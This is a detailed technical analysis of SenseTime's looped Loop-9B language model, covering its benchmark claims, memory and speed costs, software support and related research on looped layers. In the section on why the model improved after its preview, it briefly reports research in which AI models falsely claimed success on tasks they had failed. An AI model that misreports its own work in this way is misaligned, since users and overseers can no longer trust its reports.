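Developers often report results on the public tasks. *AssetForge* (2026), a paper about generating training tasks for business agents, uses all 600 and gives the model three tools and at most 50 responses per task. *Occamy-1.0* (2026), which describes an open model with 35 billion parameters, uses the same set but reruns tasks that abort or return nothing instead of counting them as failures. Rerunning can raise the score of a model that often crashes or times out, so results on the same tasks may not be fully comparable.

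### Is Loop-9B as good as a 27B model?

Only three benchmarks in the table directly test SenseTime's claim that Loop-9B is level with Qwen3.8-27B. The two models tie on AutomationBench, Loop-9B leads by 0.30 points on AIDABench, and Qwen leads by 3.24 on NL2Repo.

The lead on AIDABench is about two of the 603 tasks, which is too small to show that either model is better. The tie on AutomationBench does not prove that the models are equally good, either. A model that solves 220 of 600 tasks would typically solve about 12 more or fewer, by chance, on another set of the same size and difficulty. The results are consistent with the two models having similar ability on office and data tasks, but also with either one being a few points better.

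Two models with the same score can also succeed at different tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had nearly the same score on AutomationBench, but Shepard and Salimans found that each failed about 70 percent of the tasks the other solved. If a company replaced Qwen3.8-27B with Loop-9B, some of its automated tasks might therefore start failing, even if the overall success rate stayed the same.

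The choice of benchmarks probably helps Loop-9B. In AutomationBench and AIDABench, most of the facts a model needs are in the applications or files it receives. Loop-9B has fewer parameters for storing facts, so it would probably do worse than Qwen on questions it had to answer from memory.

Local Model Watch's table contains no such test. It has no scores for general knowledge, such as MMLU-Pro, or for mathematics, such as MATH500. Mathematics scores might have favoured Loop-9B, since the looped Ouro model was strong in mathematics.

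The table includes no image benchmark such as MMStar or ChartQA, which is a more surprising gap because Loop-9B accepts pictures. The GAIA scores appear to come from text-only questions, and about 92 percent of the input files in AIDABench are spreadsheets or similar tables. The six benchmarks therefore provide almost no evidence of how well Loop-9B reads photographs and scanned documents.

Agent tasks may also be a relatively weak area for Qwen. 吴 and 何 (2026) tested the model on their own hardware after its release on 14 August. Their article for the Chinese technology site Leiphone, *阿里开源 Qwen3.8-27B 本地实测*, described its performance as very strong but its support for agents as still lacking. If the lack of agent support affected Qwen's benchmark runs, a better harness could put it ahead of Loop-9B.

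SenseTime goes further and suggests that chips with little memory could now offer the performance of a leading 27B model. Such chips need a quantized version of Loop-9B, but the published scores are for the full 16-bit model. Local Model Watch notes that quantization may change the results slightly. The effect could be larger on long tasks, where one early mistake can spoil everything that follows. SenseTime would have to run the same benchmarks on the four-bit version to measure the difference.

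So the claim that the two models perform equally well is reasonable for office automation and data analysis, and roughly right for writing software projects. There is little evidence so far that it holds more generally.

### What changed after the preview

The official version solved 134 more AutomationBench tasks, 33 more GAIA questions and 17 more terminal tasks than the preview. The likely cause is the further training, though a better harness for the second round of tests could also have contributed. The gains are too large to be due to chance, and they can't be due to looping because both versions have the same loop.

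The score on BIRD rose by only 0.96 points, or about 15 questions if SenseTime used the usual set of 1,534. The other three benchmarks may have improved more because they require a series of actions, while a BIRD question can be answered with a single query. Small gains in reliability add up over a long series. Suppose a task takes 20 steps and any mistake causes failure. A model that gets each step right 95 percent of the time finishes 36 percent of such tasks, while one that gets each step right 98 percent of the time finishes 67 percent. That improvement is close to the one on GAIA.

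Training can make a model more reliable without making it more knowledgeable or better at reasoning. Shepard and Salimans found that, in failures on AutomationBench, models stopped searching too early or handled some items on a list and skipped the rest. In 72 percent of Opus 4.7's failures and 91 percent of Gemini's, the model reported that it had succeeded. Training can teach a model to search again or check a list before it stops. The preview may also have had a simpler problem that further training could fix quickly, such as writing its tool calls in a format that the harness couldn't read.

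Another possibility is that SenseTime trained the model on tasks very similar to the benchmarks. AutomationBench's public tasks come with a reinforcement learning environment, which Shepard and Salimans used to look for loopholes in the scoring. To rule out overlap, *AssetForge* compared its training data with all 600 public tasks and found no matches. SenseTime's announcement doesn't describe a similar check. There is no evidence that SenseTime trained on the test tasks, but a score on Zapier's private set would show whether the improvement carries over to new tasks.

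The weights of both versions are public, so outsiders could settle part of this. They could run the preview and the release in the same harness, which would remove any difference in test setup, and then read the logs to see where the preview went wrong.

The loop may still have helped indirectly, if a looped model learns more from the same agent training than an ordinary one does. SenseTime's experiment with one to four passes is a better test of that effect than any comparison between the preview and the release.

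### The weaknesses SenseTime admits

SenseTime lists complicated instructions as one of three areas where the model needs work. When a prompt defines many tools or sets several conditions at once, Loop-9B may misunderstand or omit some of them.

The two benchmarks on which Loop-9B keeps up with Qwen3.8-27B don't test this weakness much, at least in their standard setups. AIDABench gives the model a single tool. AutomationBench has hundreds of commands, but the model looks them up and sees at most five search results at a time. Many companies put the definitions of all their tools into the prompt, and Loop-9B could do worse in that setup than its scores suggest.

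The company also says that performance on coding and agent tasks is unstable, especially when the tasks are long and complex. NL2Repo, where Loop-9B trails Qwen, tests such tasks. SenseTime adds that the model can correct its own mistakes by taking more steps, which makes it more useful but takes more time and computation. Shepard and Salimans found that Claude Sonnet 4.6 cost about the same per task as Opus 4.7 ($1.81 against $1.80), despite its lower price per token, because it wrote much more. Sonnet also solved only about half as many tasks. SenseTime doesn't give token counts with its scores, so it isn't clear whether Loop-9B finishes a task with less computation than Qwen, even though it needs less for each token.

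Instability also makes a single score less informative. On AIDABench, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 59.43 with one attempt per task and 70.78, the highest score in Yang and colleagues' March comparison, when they counted the best of three. Loop-9B scored 65.31, so whether it beat Sonnet 4.5 depends on how many attempts SenseTime allowed.

The third weakness is that Loop-9B can't always produce a web page with complex 3D scenes or a lot of animation on the first try. Some examples took two or three rounds of repairs based on a user's feedback.

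SenseTime's own demonstrations took one to four rounds. For one, a website for an imaginary typeface exhibition, the user first described the general idea. A second, much longer prompt specified the layout, the order in which words should move across the screen and a transition of 1.5 to 2 seconds. Two other prompts, for a music festival poster and a photo essay about the coast, linked to existing web pages as models for the animation. SenseTime chose these examples, so they show what Loop-9B can do with detailed guidance but not how often it succeeds.

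### Distance from the strongest models

*From Repositories to Training Environments* (2026), a paper on training coding agents, lists the scores of several much larger models on two of the same benchmarks. The table combines these scores with SenseTime's figures for Loop-9B and Qwen3.8-27B.

| Model | Parameters | NL2Repo | Terminal-Bench 2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Not listed | 75.3 | 89.1 |
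| GPT-5.6 Sol | Not listed | 56.8 | 88.8 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 2.4 trillion | 55.9 | 86.6 |
| GPT-5.5 | Not listed | 45.1 | 73.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Not listed | 33.4 | 70.3 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 1 trillion | – | 67.2 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 27 billion | 44.6 | – |
| Loop-9B | 9 billion | 41.4 | 59.6 |

Loop-9B is far behind the leaders on both Terminal-Bench and NL2Repo. It failed about 40 percent of the Terminal-Bench tasks, almost four times as many as Claude Opus 5, and its NL2Repo score is a little over half of Opus 5's. The current gap is probably larger, since the table leaves out newer models such as GPT-6 Astra. Smaller differences are harder to interpret because the developers may have used different harnesses. For instance, Loop-9B beats Gemini 3.1 Pro by 8 points on NL2Repo but trails it by 11 on Terminal-Bench.

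Loop-9B does well for its size. On the terminal tasks, it scores within 8 points of Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model that stores about a hundred times as many parameters. Loop-9B also needs less than half as much computation per token. Kimi is a mixture of experts that uses 32 billion parameters for each token, while Loop-9B, which runs its middle layers twice, does computation equivalent to using about 14.6 billion.

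## Running the model: memory, speed and chips

Loop-9B's main practical attraction is that it can run on a single inexpensive graphics card. A language model uses most of its memory for its weights and KV cache. The second pass adds no weights, but its keys and values can enlarge the cache.

### The quantized versions

A four-bit weight can take only 16 values, so quantization software divides the weights into small groups and gives each group its own scale. Suppose a group contains 0.30, −0.12, 0.07 and −0.41, and its scale is 0.06. The software divides each weight by the scale, rounds the result to a whole number from −8 to 7, and stores 5, −2, 1 and −7. When the model runs, it multiplies these numbers by the scale to get 0.30, −0.12, 0.06 and −0.42. AWQ software also uses sample inputs to find the weights that affect the output most, and enlarges them before rounding so that they lose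 less precision.

In Loop-9B, a rounding error in one of the middle 24 layers affects every token twice. Without scores for the four-bit version, it isn't clear whether quantization hurts a looped model more than an ordinary one.

*SenseNova Loop-9B 正式版* gives the size of the AWQ weights as about 4.9 GB. Nine billion weights at four bits take 4.5 GB and the scales add a little, so the figure makes sense if SenseTime compressed the whole model. But many AWQ versions leave the token table and output head at 16 bits, and in Loop-9B those two parts alone would then take 4.1 GB. The download size should show whether SenseTime compressed them too.

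The GGUF files come in several sizes. Local Model Watch lists three and estimates the memory each one needs:

| GGUF version | Approximate bits per weight | File size | Estimated memory | Suggested graphics card |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q5_K_M | 5 to 6 | 6.2 GB | 7.5 GB | 8 GB |
| Q8_0 | 8 to 9 | 9.1 GB | 11.0 GB | 12 GB |
| BF16 | 16 | 17.2 GB | 20.6 GB | 24 GB |

The site adds a flat 20 percent to the file size for the cache and everything else. That may be enough for short conversations, but the cache grows with every token.

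### Does each pass keep its own cache?

SenseTime gives the minimum memory for running the four-bit model at three text lengths. Here 64K means 65,536 tokens, and a GiB is about 7 percent larger than a GB.

| Text length | 8-bit KV cache | 4-bit KV cache |
|---|---|---|
| 64K tokens | about 10 GiB | about 9 GiB |
| 128K tokens | about 12 GiB | about 10 GiB |
| 256K tokens | about 15 GiB | about 12 GiB |

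The table makes it possible to check how Loop-9B handles the cache. Each full-attention layer has four KV heads, and each head stores a key and a value for every token. SenseTime's specification tables don't give the length of these lists, but dividing the hidden size of 4,096 by the 16 attention heads gives 256 numbers. One run of one layer therefore stores

4 heads × 256 numbers × 2 (key and value) = 2,048 numbers per token

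At eight bits per number, the keys and values from one full-attention run take 2 KiB per token (a KiB is 1,024 bytes). Loop-9B runs full attention 14 times for each token, so it needs 28 KiB per token if every run stores its own keys and values. If the two passes shared a cache, each of the eight full-attention layers would store only one set, and the cache would take 16 KiB per token.

| Change in memory | SenseTime's table | Separate caches | Shared cache |
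|---|---|---|---|
| From 64K to 256K tokens, 8-bit cache | 5 GiB | 5.25 GiB | 3 GiB |
| From 64K to 256K tokens, 4-bit cache | 3 GiB | 2.6 GiB | 1.5 GiB |
| From a 4-bit to an 8-bit cache, at 256K tokens | 3 GiB | 3.5 GiB | 2 GiB |

Loop-9B seems to keep a separate cache for each pass, as Nanbeige4.2-3B does. If the caches are separate, adding a fixed 8.25 GiB to their calculated size reproduces all six of SenseTime's figures after rounding, while no fixed amount does so for a shared cache. The calculation assumes that keys and values have a length of 256, but a shared cache would match the table only if they were more than 1.4 times as long.

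The fixed 8.25 GiB is 3.7 GiB more than the 4.9 GB of weights. SenseTime doesn't break down the difference, but it must include working memory and anything left out of the weight figure, possibly the uncompressed token table and output head. The summaries kept by the linear-attention layers take up little of it. If these layers have the same design as those in Qwen3.5-9B, each layer run needs about 2 MiB at 32 bits, so the 42 runs need about 84 MiB, regardless of text length.

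At the same rate, the full 512K-token context would need about 22 GiB with an 8-bit cache or 15 GiB with a 4-bit one. SenseTime's table only covers contexts up to half that length. The estimate for the smallest GGUF file looks optimistic for long contexts, because its 1.3 GB allowance would hold fewer than 25,000 tokens of 16-bit cache even if the cache used all of it.

The memory saved by looping depends on which model Loop-9B is compared with. A model with 56 distinct layers would need the same cache and another 5.2 billion weights, which would take 2.6 GB at four bits. A model that ran Loop-9B's 32 layers once would have the same weights but a cache 3 GiB smaller at 256K tokens. SenseTime emphasises the comparison with Qwen3.8-27B, against which Loop-9B saves about 9 GB of weights at four bits.

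A company that serves many people at once benefits less, because all its users can share one copy of the weights but each conversation needs its own cache. Thirty-two conversations of 64K tokens would need 56 GiB of 8-bit cache, compared with 32 GiB if the layers ran only once.

### Why the second pass slows the model down

Running 56 layers instead of 32 takes 1.75 times as much layer computation per token. The output head runs only once, so the total rises a little less, from 7.9 billion to 13.1 billion multiplications.

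When a model writes for one user, however, fetching the weights from the chip's main memory for each new token usually takes longer than multiplying by them. The fast memory inside the processor is too small to keep the weights between passes. On Nvidia's H800, a data-centre chip, it holds about 50 MB, while a single layer of Loop-9B takes about 110 MB even at four bits. By the time the second pass reaches layer 4, the processor has run 23 other layers, so the chip has to fetch layer 4 again.

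With four-bit weights, a graphics card has to read 6.6 GB of weights for each token Loop-9B generates. A card that reads 1,000 GB per second, about as much as an RTX 4090, can therefore generate at most about 150 tokens per second. The card also has to read the KV cache, which adds another 7.5 GB per token at a context length of 256K tokens.

| Model | GB of weights read per token | Upper limit, short text | Upper limit, 256K tokens |
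|---|---|---|---|
| Loop-9B's 32 layers run once | 4.0 | 250 tokens/s | 120 tokens/s |
| Loop-9B | 6.6 | 150 tokens/s | 70 tokens/s |
| Ordinary 27B model | about 13 | 75 tokens/s | – |

Real speeds are lower, but the proportions should be roughly right. Loop-9B should be noticeably slower than an ordinary 9B model and up to twice as fast as a 27B one.

When the model reads a long prompt, it can process many tokens together, so one fetch of the weights serves all of them and computation becomes the limit. Full attention then accounts for much of that computation. For a token beyond about position 105,000, comparing it with all the earlier ones and blending their values takes more multiplications than applying all the layers' weights. The second pass multiplies both kinds of work by 1.75, so a user who gives Loop-9B a long report will wait longer for the first word of the answer as well as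 for the rest.

SenseTime says it chose two passes with efficiency in mind. More passes would leave the download unchanged but raise the other costs steadily:

| Passes | Layers run | Multiplications per token | 8-bit cache at 256K tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32 | 7.9 billion | 4 GiB |
| 2 | 56 | 13.1 billion | 7 GiB |
| 3 | 80 | 18.3 billion | 10 GiB |
| 4 | 104 | 23.5 billion | 13 GiB |

Looped models generally have these drawbacks. *Parallel Loop Transformer for Efficient Test-Time Computation Scaling* (2025), from ByteDance, argues that they make ordinary loops impractical for fast applications. It proposes running different passes for different tokens at the same time. While one token is in its second pass, the next can already be in its first, so the chip fetches the weights once for both. Loop-9B's published design doesn't do this, so the next token can't start until the current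 one has finished both passes.

### Measured speeds

SenseTime has published speed measurements with the draft model it released on 20 November. The draft model has 967 million parameters in five layers and uses Loop-9B's token table and output head. It proposes five tokens at a time by default. For example, it might propose "degrees Celsius at sea level" after "Water boils at one hundred". Loop-9B checks all five in one forward pass. If it would have chosen the same first three words but a different fourth, it keeps the three and adds its own fourth word, so one fetch of the weights produces four tokens instead of one.

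The test used 3,030 prompts from nine sets of benchmark questions, with the 16-bit model divided among four H800 chips. Local Model Watch reproduces the results:

| Requests at once | Loop-9B alone (tokens/s) | With draft model (tokens/s) | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 125.6 | 268.4 | 2.14 |
| 8 | 754.0 | 1,392.8 | 1.85 |
| 32 | 1,899.3 | 2,550.6 | 1.34 |

The speeds are totals for all requests. With 32 requests, each user gets about 59 tokens per second without the draft model and 80 with it. The draft model helps less as requests increase because the chips already use each fetch of the weights for 32 tokens. This leaves less spare computing power, and checking wrong guesses wastes some of it.

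Even the speed for a single request is well below the memory limit. Each token requires reading 26 GB of 16-bit weights. Four H800s, each reading about 3,350 GB per second, could do that in 2 milliseconds, but Loop-9B took 8 milliseconds per token. Its depth probably explains much of the difference. When several chips share each layer, they normally have to exchange results after every attention part and every feed-forward part, which means 112 exchanges per token in Loop-9B. Running each layer once would require only 64, so looping adds delay here too.

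The draft model more than makes up for the expected slowdown when there are few requests, but an ordinary 9B model could use one too. SenseTime has not published the speed of an ordinary 9B model, or of Loop-9B with a single pass, on the same hardware, so the slowdown from the second pass remains an estimate. There are also no comparable measurements for the four-bit version on a home graphics card, where low memory use matters most.

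### Which software can run it

The most direct way to run Loop-9B is with Transformers and the model code in SenseTime's download. SenseTime verified the preview with Transformers 5.18.0, PyTorch 2.11.0 and Nvidia's CUDA 13.0, and gives the same setup for the official version. The user has to set the trust_remote_code option, which lets Python code from the download run on their computer. This is normal for a new architecture, but it requires more trust than loading weights alone, so a cautious company would read the code first.

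SenseTime recommends serving many users with LightLLM, an open-source program that handles several requests together. SenseTime's example uses four graphics cards and a ready-made software package. Local Model Watch also describes LightLLM as the way to run the AWQ version. On 23 November, users who wanted to run the draft model still had to download a development branch of LightLLM because the supporting code had not reached the main version.

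The GGUF files are meant for llama.cpp, a program that runs models on ordinary computers. *Transformers now runs llama.cpp quants* (Sun, 2026) explains that llama.cpp's engine also powers Ollama and LM Studio, which are easier to use. Accounts differ on whether the standard version of llama.cpp can run Loop-9B. A Local Model Watch article says all three programs run the files as they are, but the article's summary refers to instructions for building a compatible version of llama.cpp.

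Running the model in llama.cpp probably required a special build at release. Local Model Watch bases its statement on the file format, but a GGUF file contains weights and settings, not the code that runs the layers. Llama.cpp needs its own code to repeat layers 4 to 27, keep a separate cache for each pass and mix the two residual streams. For an earlier looped model, IQuest-Coder-V1-40B-Loop-Instruct, a developer had to write a wrapper for llama.cpp that runs the loop twice and a cache that keeps the first pass's keys and values, according to a post on Hugging Face. The Hugging Face page for LoopCoder-v2 similarly directs users to a modified version of vLLM, a popular serving program.

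The standard llama.cpp may since have added support for Loop-9B, as its developers often add new architectures. Ollama and LM Studio would then need to update their copies of the engine. On 23 November, Local Model Watch found the draft model's architecture in the code of both llama.cpp and vLLM, but this doesn't show that either program could run Loop-9B itself, and the draft model is useless without Loop-9B.

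### MetaX and Cambricon

Two Chinese AI chip designers, MetaX and Cambricon, announced support for Loop-9B on the evening of its release. MetaX called itself the first domestic computing platform to support the model, according to *沐曦股份完成日日新SenseNova Loop-9B模型Day 0适配* (2026) in the Chinese business newspaper 每日经济新闻. About an hour later, the newspaper reported that Cambricon had also finished its "Day 0" adaptation, meaning support that is ready on launch day.

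Such announcements are routine. Three days later, MetaX made a similar one for Tencent's Hy4 model, as 每日经济新闻 reported in *沐曦股份曦云C系列GPU率先完成腾讯混元Hy4 Day 0适配* (2026). Neither company gave speed, memory or accuracy figures for Loop-9B, so the announcements show only that the model runs on their chips.

Getting a new architecture to run can still take work. Most AI software is written first for Nvidia's chips, so other manufacturers have to supply their own versions of the basic operations. Elecfans' *寒武纪成功适配DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp模型* (2025) describes how Cambricon did this for a DeepSeek model with a new form of attention. Its engineers first wrote the operations in the programming language Triton to get the model running quickly, then rewrote important ones in Cambricon's own language to make them faster. For Loop-9B, they would have needed operations for linear attention and mHC, as well as the right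 order of layers. The loop is probably the easy part, because the second pass repeats operations from the first.

The DeepSeek model also shows why small models appeal to these companies. Cambricon's guide specified four servers with eight cards each to run it, whereas the four-bit version of Loop-9B needs 10 to 15 GiB of memory for texts of up to 256K tokens with an 8-bit cache. A customer can try Loop-9B on one card, without the fast connections and extra software that large clusters require. Memory is a sensitive point for Chinese chip makers because in December 2024 the US restricted exports to China of high-bandwidth memory, the fast and expensive type that the strongest AI chips use. A model that needs less memory can run on cheaper cards with other types of memory.

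On larger cards, the saving leaves room for more users. By SenseTime's figures, MetaX's 64 GB C500 could in principle hold the four-bit model and about 30 conversations of 64K tokens each.

Looping is less helpful when a chip's memory is slow as well as small. Cheaper memory is usually slower, and the chip has to read Loop-9B's middle layers twice for every token. At 300 GB per second, the four-bit model could write at most about 45 tokens per second for one user, compared with about 75 if the same layers ran only once. That is still fast enough for a chat, but an agent that writes tens of thousands of tokens per task would take noticeably longer to finish.

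## How much the second pass adds: the evidence of November and December 2026

The second pass raises Loop-9B's computation per token by about two thirds and its KV cache by three quarters. The most direct evidence of its benefit to users is an experiment SenseTime describes in *SenseNova Loop-9B 正式版*.

### One to four loops

SenseTime compared a baseline 9B model, which runs every layer once, with versions that run the loop block two, three or four times. Each version used the same loop count in training and testing, and SenseTime kept the training data and other settings the same. There were four tests. LiveCodeBench V6 consists of programming problems from online contests, and two parts of AIDABench cover answering questions about data and drawing charts. SenseTime doesn't describe the fourth test, Workbuddy-office, but the name suggests office work. A dash in the table means that the announcement's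 text gives no figure.

| Test | Best loop count | Gain over one loop | Gain from two loops to four |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIDABench, questions | 3 | 6.42% | – |
| Workbuddy-office | 3 | 16.93% | – |
| LiveCodeBench V6 | 4 | 8.10% | 1.04 points |
| AIDABench, charts | 4 | 8.55% | 1.35 points |

In the last two columns, the gains over one loop are in percent, probably of the one-loop model's score, while the other gains are in percentage points. If the one-loop model scored 60 on both LiveCodeBench and the chart tasks, the total gains would be 4.9 and 5.1 points. The second loop would account for 3.8 points of each, and the third and fourth together for the rest.

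A different baseline score would change these numbers, but the second loop would probably still contribute more than half the gain. This holds as long as the baseline is above 26 on LiveCodeBench and 32 on the charts. The released model scores 65 on AIDABench overall, so a chart score below 32 would be surprising. If SenseTime meant percentage points throughout, the second loop's share would be even larger, at about 85 percent.

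The results support SenseTime's decision to release the model with two loops. Going from two loops to four would take 1.8 times as much computation per token and add only about one point. On two tests, the score peaked at three loops and fell at four.

The second loop's likely gain of a few points is also small compared with the improvement from the preview to the official version, which was as large as 19 points on Terminal-Bench. The comparison is rough because the tests differ, but it suggests that later training matters at least as much as the loop for agent tasks.

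### How much could be chance

SenseTime's text reports no repeated runs or margins of error. About 115 of AIDABench's 603 tasks require a chart, so a gain of 1.35 points corresponds to one or two charts. A model that succeeds on 60 percent of such tasks would typically score 4 or 5 points higher or lower, by chance, on another set of 115. All the versions attempted the same tasks, which makes the comparison somewhat more precise, but a difference of one or two charts is still too small to mean much.

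Reporting the best of several loop counts also makes the gains look larger. If looping had no effect and the four versions differed only by luck, at least one of the three looped versions would still beat the baseline on any one test three times out of four. This would happen on all four tests about a third of the time. Improvement on every test is therefore weak evidence by itself.

The sizes of the gains are more convincing. A 17 percent gain on Workbuddy-office is unlikely to be luck unless the test is very small. If the assumed scores are about right, the two-loop version also beat the baseline by several points on LiveCodeBench and the charts. The second pass probably helps, but the experiment can't show whether three loops are better than four for any particular task.

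Training is another source of random variation, because two models that start from different random numbers end up with slightly different abilities even when everything else is the same. SenseTime could measure this variation by training each version several times. That would be expensive for a 9B model, but SenseTime could use a smaller one.

### The comparison SenseTime didn't make

All four versions have roughly the same number of weights and were trained on the same data, but they used different amounts of computation. If the loop ran throughout training, the four-loop version used about three times as much training computation as the baseline. Some of its advantage might therefore come from extra computation that could also have improved an ordinary model.

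Two other models would help to separate the effects. The table compares them with Loop-9B, again assuming that the loop ran throughout training.

| Model | Stored weights | Training data | Training computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 layers run once (SenseTime's baseline) | same | same | 40% less |
| 32 layers run once, trained for longer | same | 66% more | same |
| 56 distinct layers | 58% more | same | same |

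SenseTime has not published a comparison of Loop-9B with either the model trained for longer or the model with 56 distinct layers. The first comparison would show whether a developer gets more from a second pass or from more data, and the second would show how much Loop-9B loses by reusing weights.

SenseTime's baseline is still the right one for someone whose graphics card has room for only nine billion weights, because it tests whether the same weights work better with a second pass. It doesn't show that looping is the best use of the extra computation, or that looping can replace the weights of a much larger model.

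A model with 56 distinct layers could do everything Loop-9B can, because its second set of 24 middle layers could have the same weights as the first, or different weights wherever that worked better. Such a model would have about 14 billion parameters, so if Loop-9B really matches a good 27B model, the second pass is unlikely to be the whole reason. SenseTime's data and later training probably account for much of the result.

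The argument assumes that training finds the best weights, which it doesn't always do. A looped model has fewer weights to learn and may find a more general solution. In experiments by Saunshi and colleagues, some looped models beat deeper ordinary ones at reasoning. Experiments that compare looped and distinct layers directly could show whether this happens often enough to matter.

### Looped and distinct layers with little data

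Hotta, Kobashi and colleagues (2026) made both kinds of comparison with small models in *Loop Before You Leap*. They trained each model on only 100 million words, going through the text about ten times. That is the word limit in BabyLM, a research competition that tests how well models can learn from roughly as much language as a child hears. The looped model ran 12 layers four times, and the ordinary models had 12, 24 or 48 distinct layers.

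The main test was BLiMP, which checks whether the model assigns a higher probability to the grammatical sentence in pairs such as "the dogs bark" and "the dogs barks". The researchers trained every model three times from different random starts. They registered their plan for the deeper models before seeing those models' final results, so they could not choose a favourable analysis afterwards.

| Model | Parameters | Layers run | BLiMP, text only | BLiMP, text and images | Error on unseen captions |
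|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 layers, run once | 97 million | 12 | 75.2 | 71.4 | 5.84 |
| 12 layers, run four times | 97 million | 48 | 76.2 | 72.3 | 5.83 |
| 24 distinct layers | 180 million | 24 | 73.8 | 71.0 | 6.35 |
| 48 distinct layers | 350 million | 48 | 70.8 | 68.6 | 7.24 |

The looped model beat the 48-layer model by 5.4 points on text with the same computation per token. But this result applies mainly when training data is scarce. The deeper models predicted their training text better and unseen text worse, which suggests they had memorised the training text. Sharing weights limits how much a model can memorise, which helps when it is trained on the same text ten times. Hotta and colleagues did not try stronger methods of reducing memorisation, such as dropout, which switches off random parts of the model during training and might have helped the deeper models.

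Developers of commercial models train on trillions of tokens and repeat much less of their data, so extra weights usually help them. The result may be more relevant to later training stages, when a developer trains several times on a small set of carefully chosen examples.

SenseTime's experiment corresponds to the first two rows, where the models have the same weights and different loop counts. Four passes raised the text score by less than one point. A difference this small could easily arise by chance, since each model had three runs and identical runs differed by about half a point. This doesn't contradict SenseTime's larger gains, because BLiMP tests grammar, which takes less step-by-step reasoning than programming or data analysis.

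The models trained on images and captions are relevant because Loop-9B also reads images. Looping did not reduce the decline in grammar that came with this training, and no looped version averaged higher than the ordinary 12-layer model on questions about pictures. However, these models received each picture as a single list of numbers. LoopVL, which keeps a separate list for each part of the picture, did benefit from its loops.

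### Looped and distinct layers at equal computation

With more data, distinct layers tend to do better on language than repeated ones. Hotta and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Schwethelm, Rueckert and Kaissis, who found that replacing distinct layers with repeated ones made text prediction worse for the same amount of training computation. Xu and colleagues got the same result in experiments for their Loo-P method, which adjusts how strongly each pass changes the residual stream.

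The ordinary model, with 20 distinct layers and 191 million parameters, reached a perplexity of 12.6 after training on 15 billion tokens. The looped models of the same depth did worse, reaching 13.7 without the Loo-P adjustments and 13.0 with them. The adjustments recovered more than half of what the model lost by sharing weights.

In Saunshi and colleagues' experiment, running the layers twice, as Loop-9B does, closed about a third of the perplexity gap. If Loop-9B behaved the same way, its second pass would improve text prediction about a third as much as adding 24 layers with their own weights. This is only a rough guide, since their model was about a ninth of Loop-9B's size and repeated its whole stack.

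Xu and colleagues found that looping did much better on images. They changed the designs of three existing models so that the middle layers ran four times, and compared each with an ordinary version that used the same amount of computation. The first model works out camera positions and reconstructs a 3D scene from photographs, the second generates a picture of a given class, such as a breed of dog, and the third generates pictures from written descriptions.

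| Task and measure | Distinct layers | Looped, same computation | Parameters saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3D scenes: accurate camera positions (higher is better) | 74.6% | 77.7% | 35% |
| Pictures of a class: gFID (lower is better) | 2.26 | 2.75 | 36% |
| Pictures from descriptions: GenEval (higher is better) | 85.3% | 85.8% | 45% |
| Pictures from descriptions: FID (lower is better) | 26.3 | 27.6 | 45% |

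FID and gFID measure how far a collection of generated pictures differs from real ones, and GenEval measures whether a picture contains what its description specifies. The looped model did clearly better than the ordinary one on 3D scenes and worse on pictures of a given class. On pictures generated from descriptions, it followed the text slightly better, but its pictures were less realistic as a collection. With eight passes, the looped class model matched the ordinary one on gFID, at 2.24, but used 1.4 times as much computation.

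How the loop was built mattered here too. In the model that generates images from text descriptions, a plain loop scored 82.4 percent on GenEval, below the 84.5 percent of a model that stored the same number of weights and ran them once. The extra passes lowered the score until the researchers adjusted the residual stream.

Xu and colleagues suggest that looping works best when each stage can improve a draft in the same way. A model that reconstructs a room from photographs can keep correcting the same scene, whereas a language model may need different operations at different depths. Xu and colleagues didn't test this explanation directly, and the models also differed in design and training data.

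FaceMind, a Chinese start-up, applied looping to video generation. 新智元's *Loop大爆发！中国团队打响AI架构翻身仗* (2026) reports that FaceMind's model, whose main part has 94 million parameters, beat a model with five billion on seven of 16 measures, did worse on eight and tied on one. FaceMind ran the tests itself, and the models differed in much more than the loop, so the result is weak evidence about the effect of looping in particular.

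Loop-9B takes images as input but produces text, so Xu and colleagues' language results probably apply to it better than their image results do. Their language test measured only text prediction, though, and they note that looping might do better on reasoning. LiveCodeBench and the AIDABench tasks require several steps of reasoning, so SenseTime may have tested looping on the kind of task where it helps most.

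### GLM-5.4: the same idea at 750 billion parameters

On 23 November 2026, the Chinese AI company Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, announced GLM-5.4. 罗 (2026), in *智谱发布GLM-5.4，瞄准泛AI编程领域*, reports that this is Zhipu's first flagship model with a looped design. GLM-5.4 has 750 billion parameters, and Zhipu says it performs comparably to models with two to three trillion. That would make it comparable to models about three or four times its size, an advantage similar to the one SenseTime claims for Loop-9B.

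*GLM-5.4 Runs Its Middle Layers Twice* (Maier, 2026) describes that model's design based on Zhipu's own account. The first 26 layers run once, the next 28 run twice, and the last 24 run once. Each token therefore goes through 106 layer runs, 36 percent more than in a single pass through the 78 stored layers. Loop-9B repeats a much larger share of its layers, which increases its layer runs by 75 percent over a single pass.

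Zhipu made its looped model by adding the loop to the finished GLM-5 base model and continuing training, because looped models trained from scratch had tended to fall behind ordinary ones on the same training budget. Nanbeige LLM Lab had found that looping from the start works better than converting a model later. These findings can both be true, because Nanbeige compared two ways of making a looped model, while Zhipu was concerned with how looped models compare with ordinary ones.

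Zhipu had to solve several problems to make the second pass work. At first, the numbers in the residual stream grew from pass to pass, and the later layers received inputs unlike any from their original training. Zhipu added a gate, a small set of weights that controls how much of a pass's result is kept for each token. After training, the first pass made small changes and the second made its full update. Loop-9B addresses the same kind of problem differently, with two residual streams.

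GLM-5.4 also handles the KV cache differently from Loop-9B. Its second pass reuses the keys and values that the first pass selected, and adds its own only for recent tokens (128, according to Zhipu's diagram). It therefore adds almost nothing to the cache on long documents, whereas Loop-9B's second pass appears to add 3 GiB at 256K tokens with an 8-bit cache. Zhipu's method could be useful to SenseTime, although Nanbeige LLM Lab lost some of the loop's benefit when it shared a cache between passes.

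### Zhipu's 30B trial

Zhipu's best evidence comes from a smaller model with 30 billion parameters. The company compared versions with and without the loop, which had the same number of parameters. The looped version used about 10 percent more training computation in total. Maier gives these scores, with thinking mode on:

| Test | What it covers | Without loop | With loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME25 | Competition mathematics | 19.17 | 30.42 |
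| GPQA-Diamond | Graduate-level science | 47.58 | 56.26 |
| AA-LCR | Reasoning over long texts | 40.33 | 47.67 |
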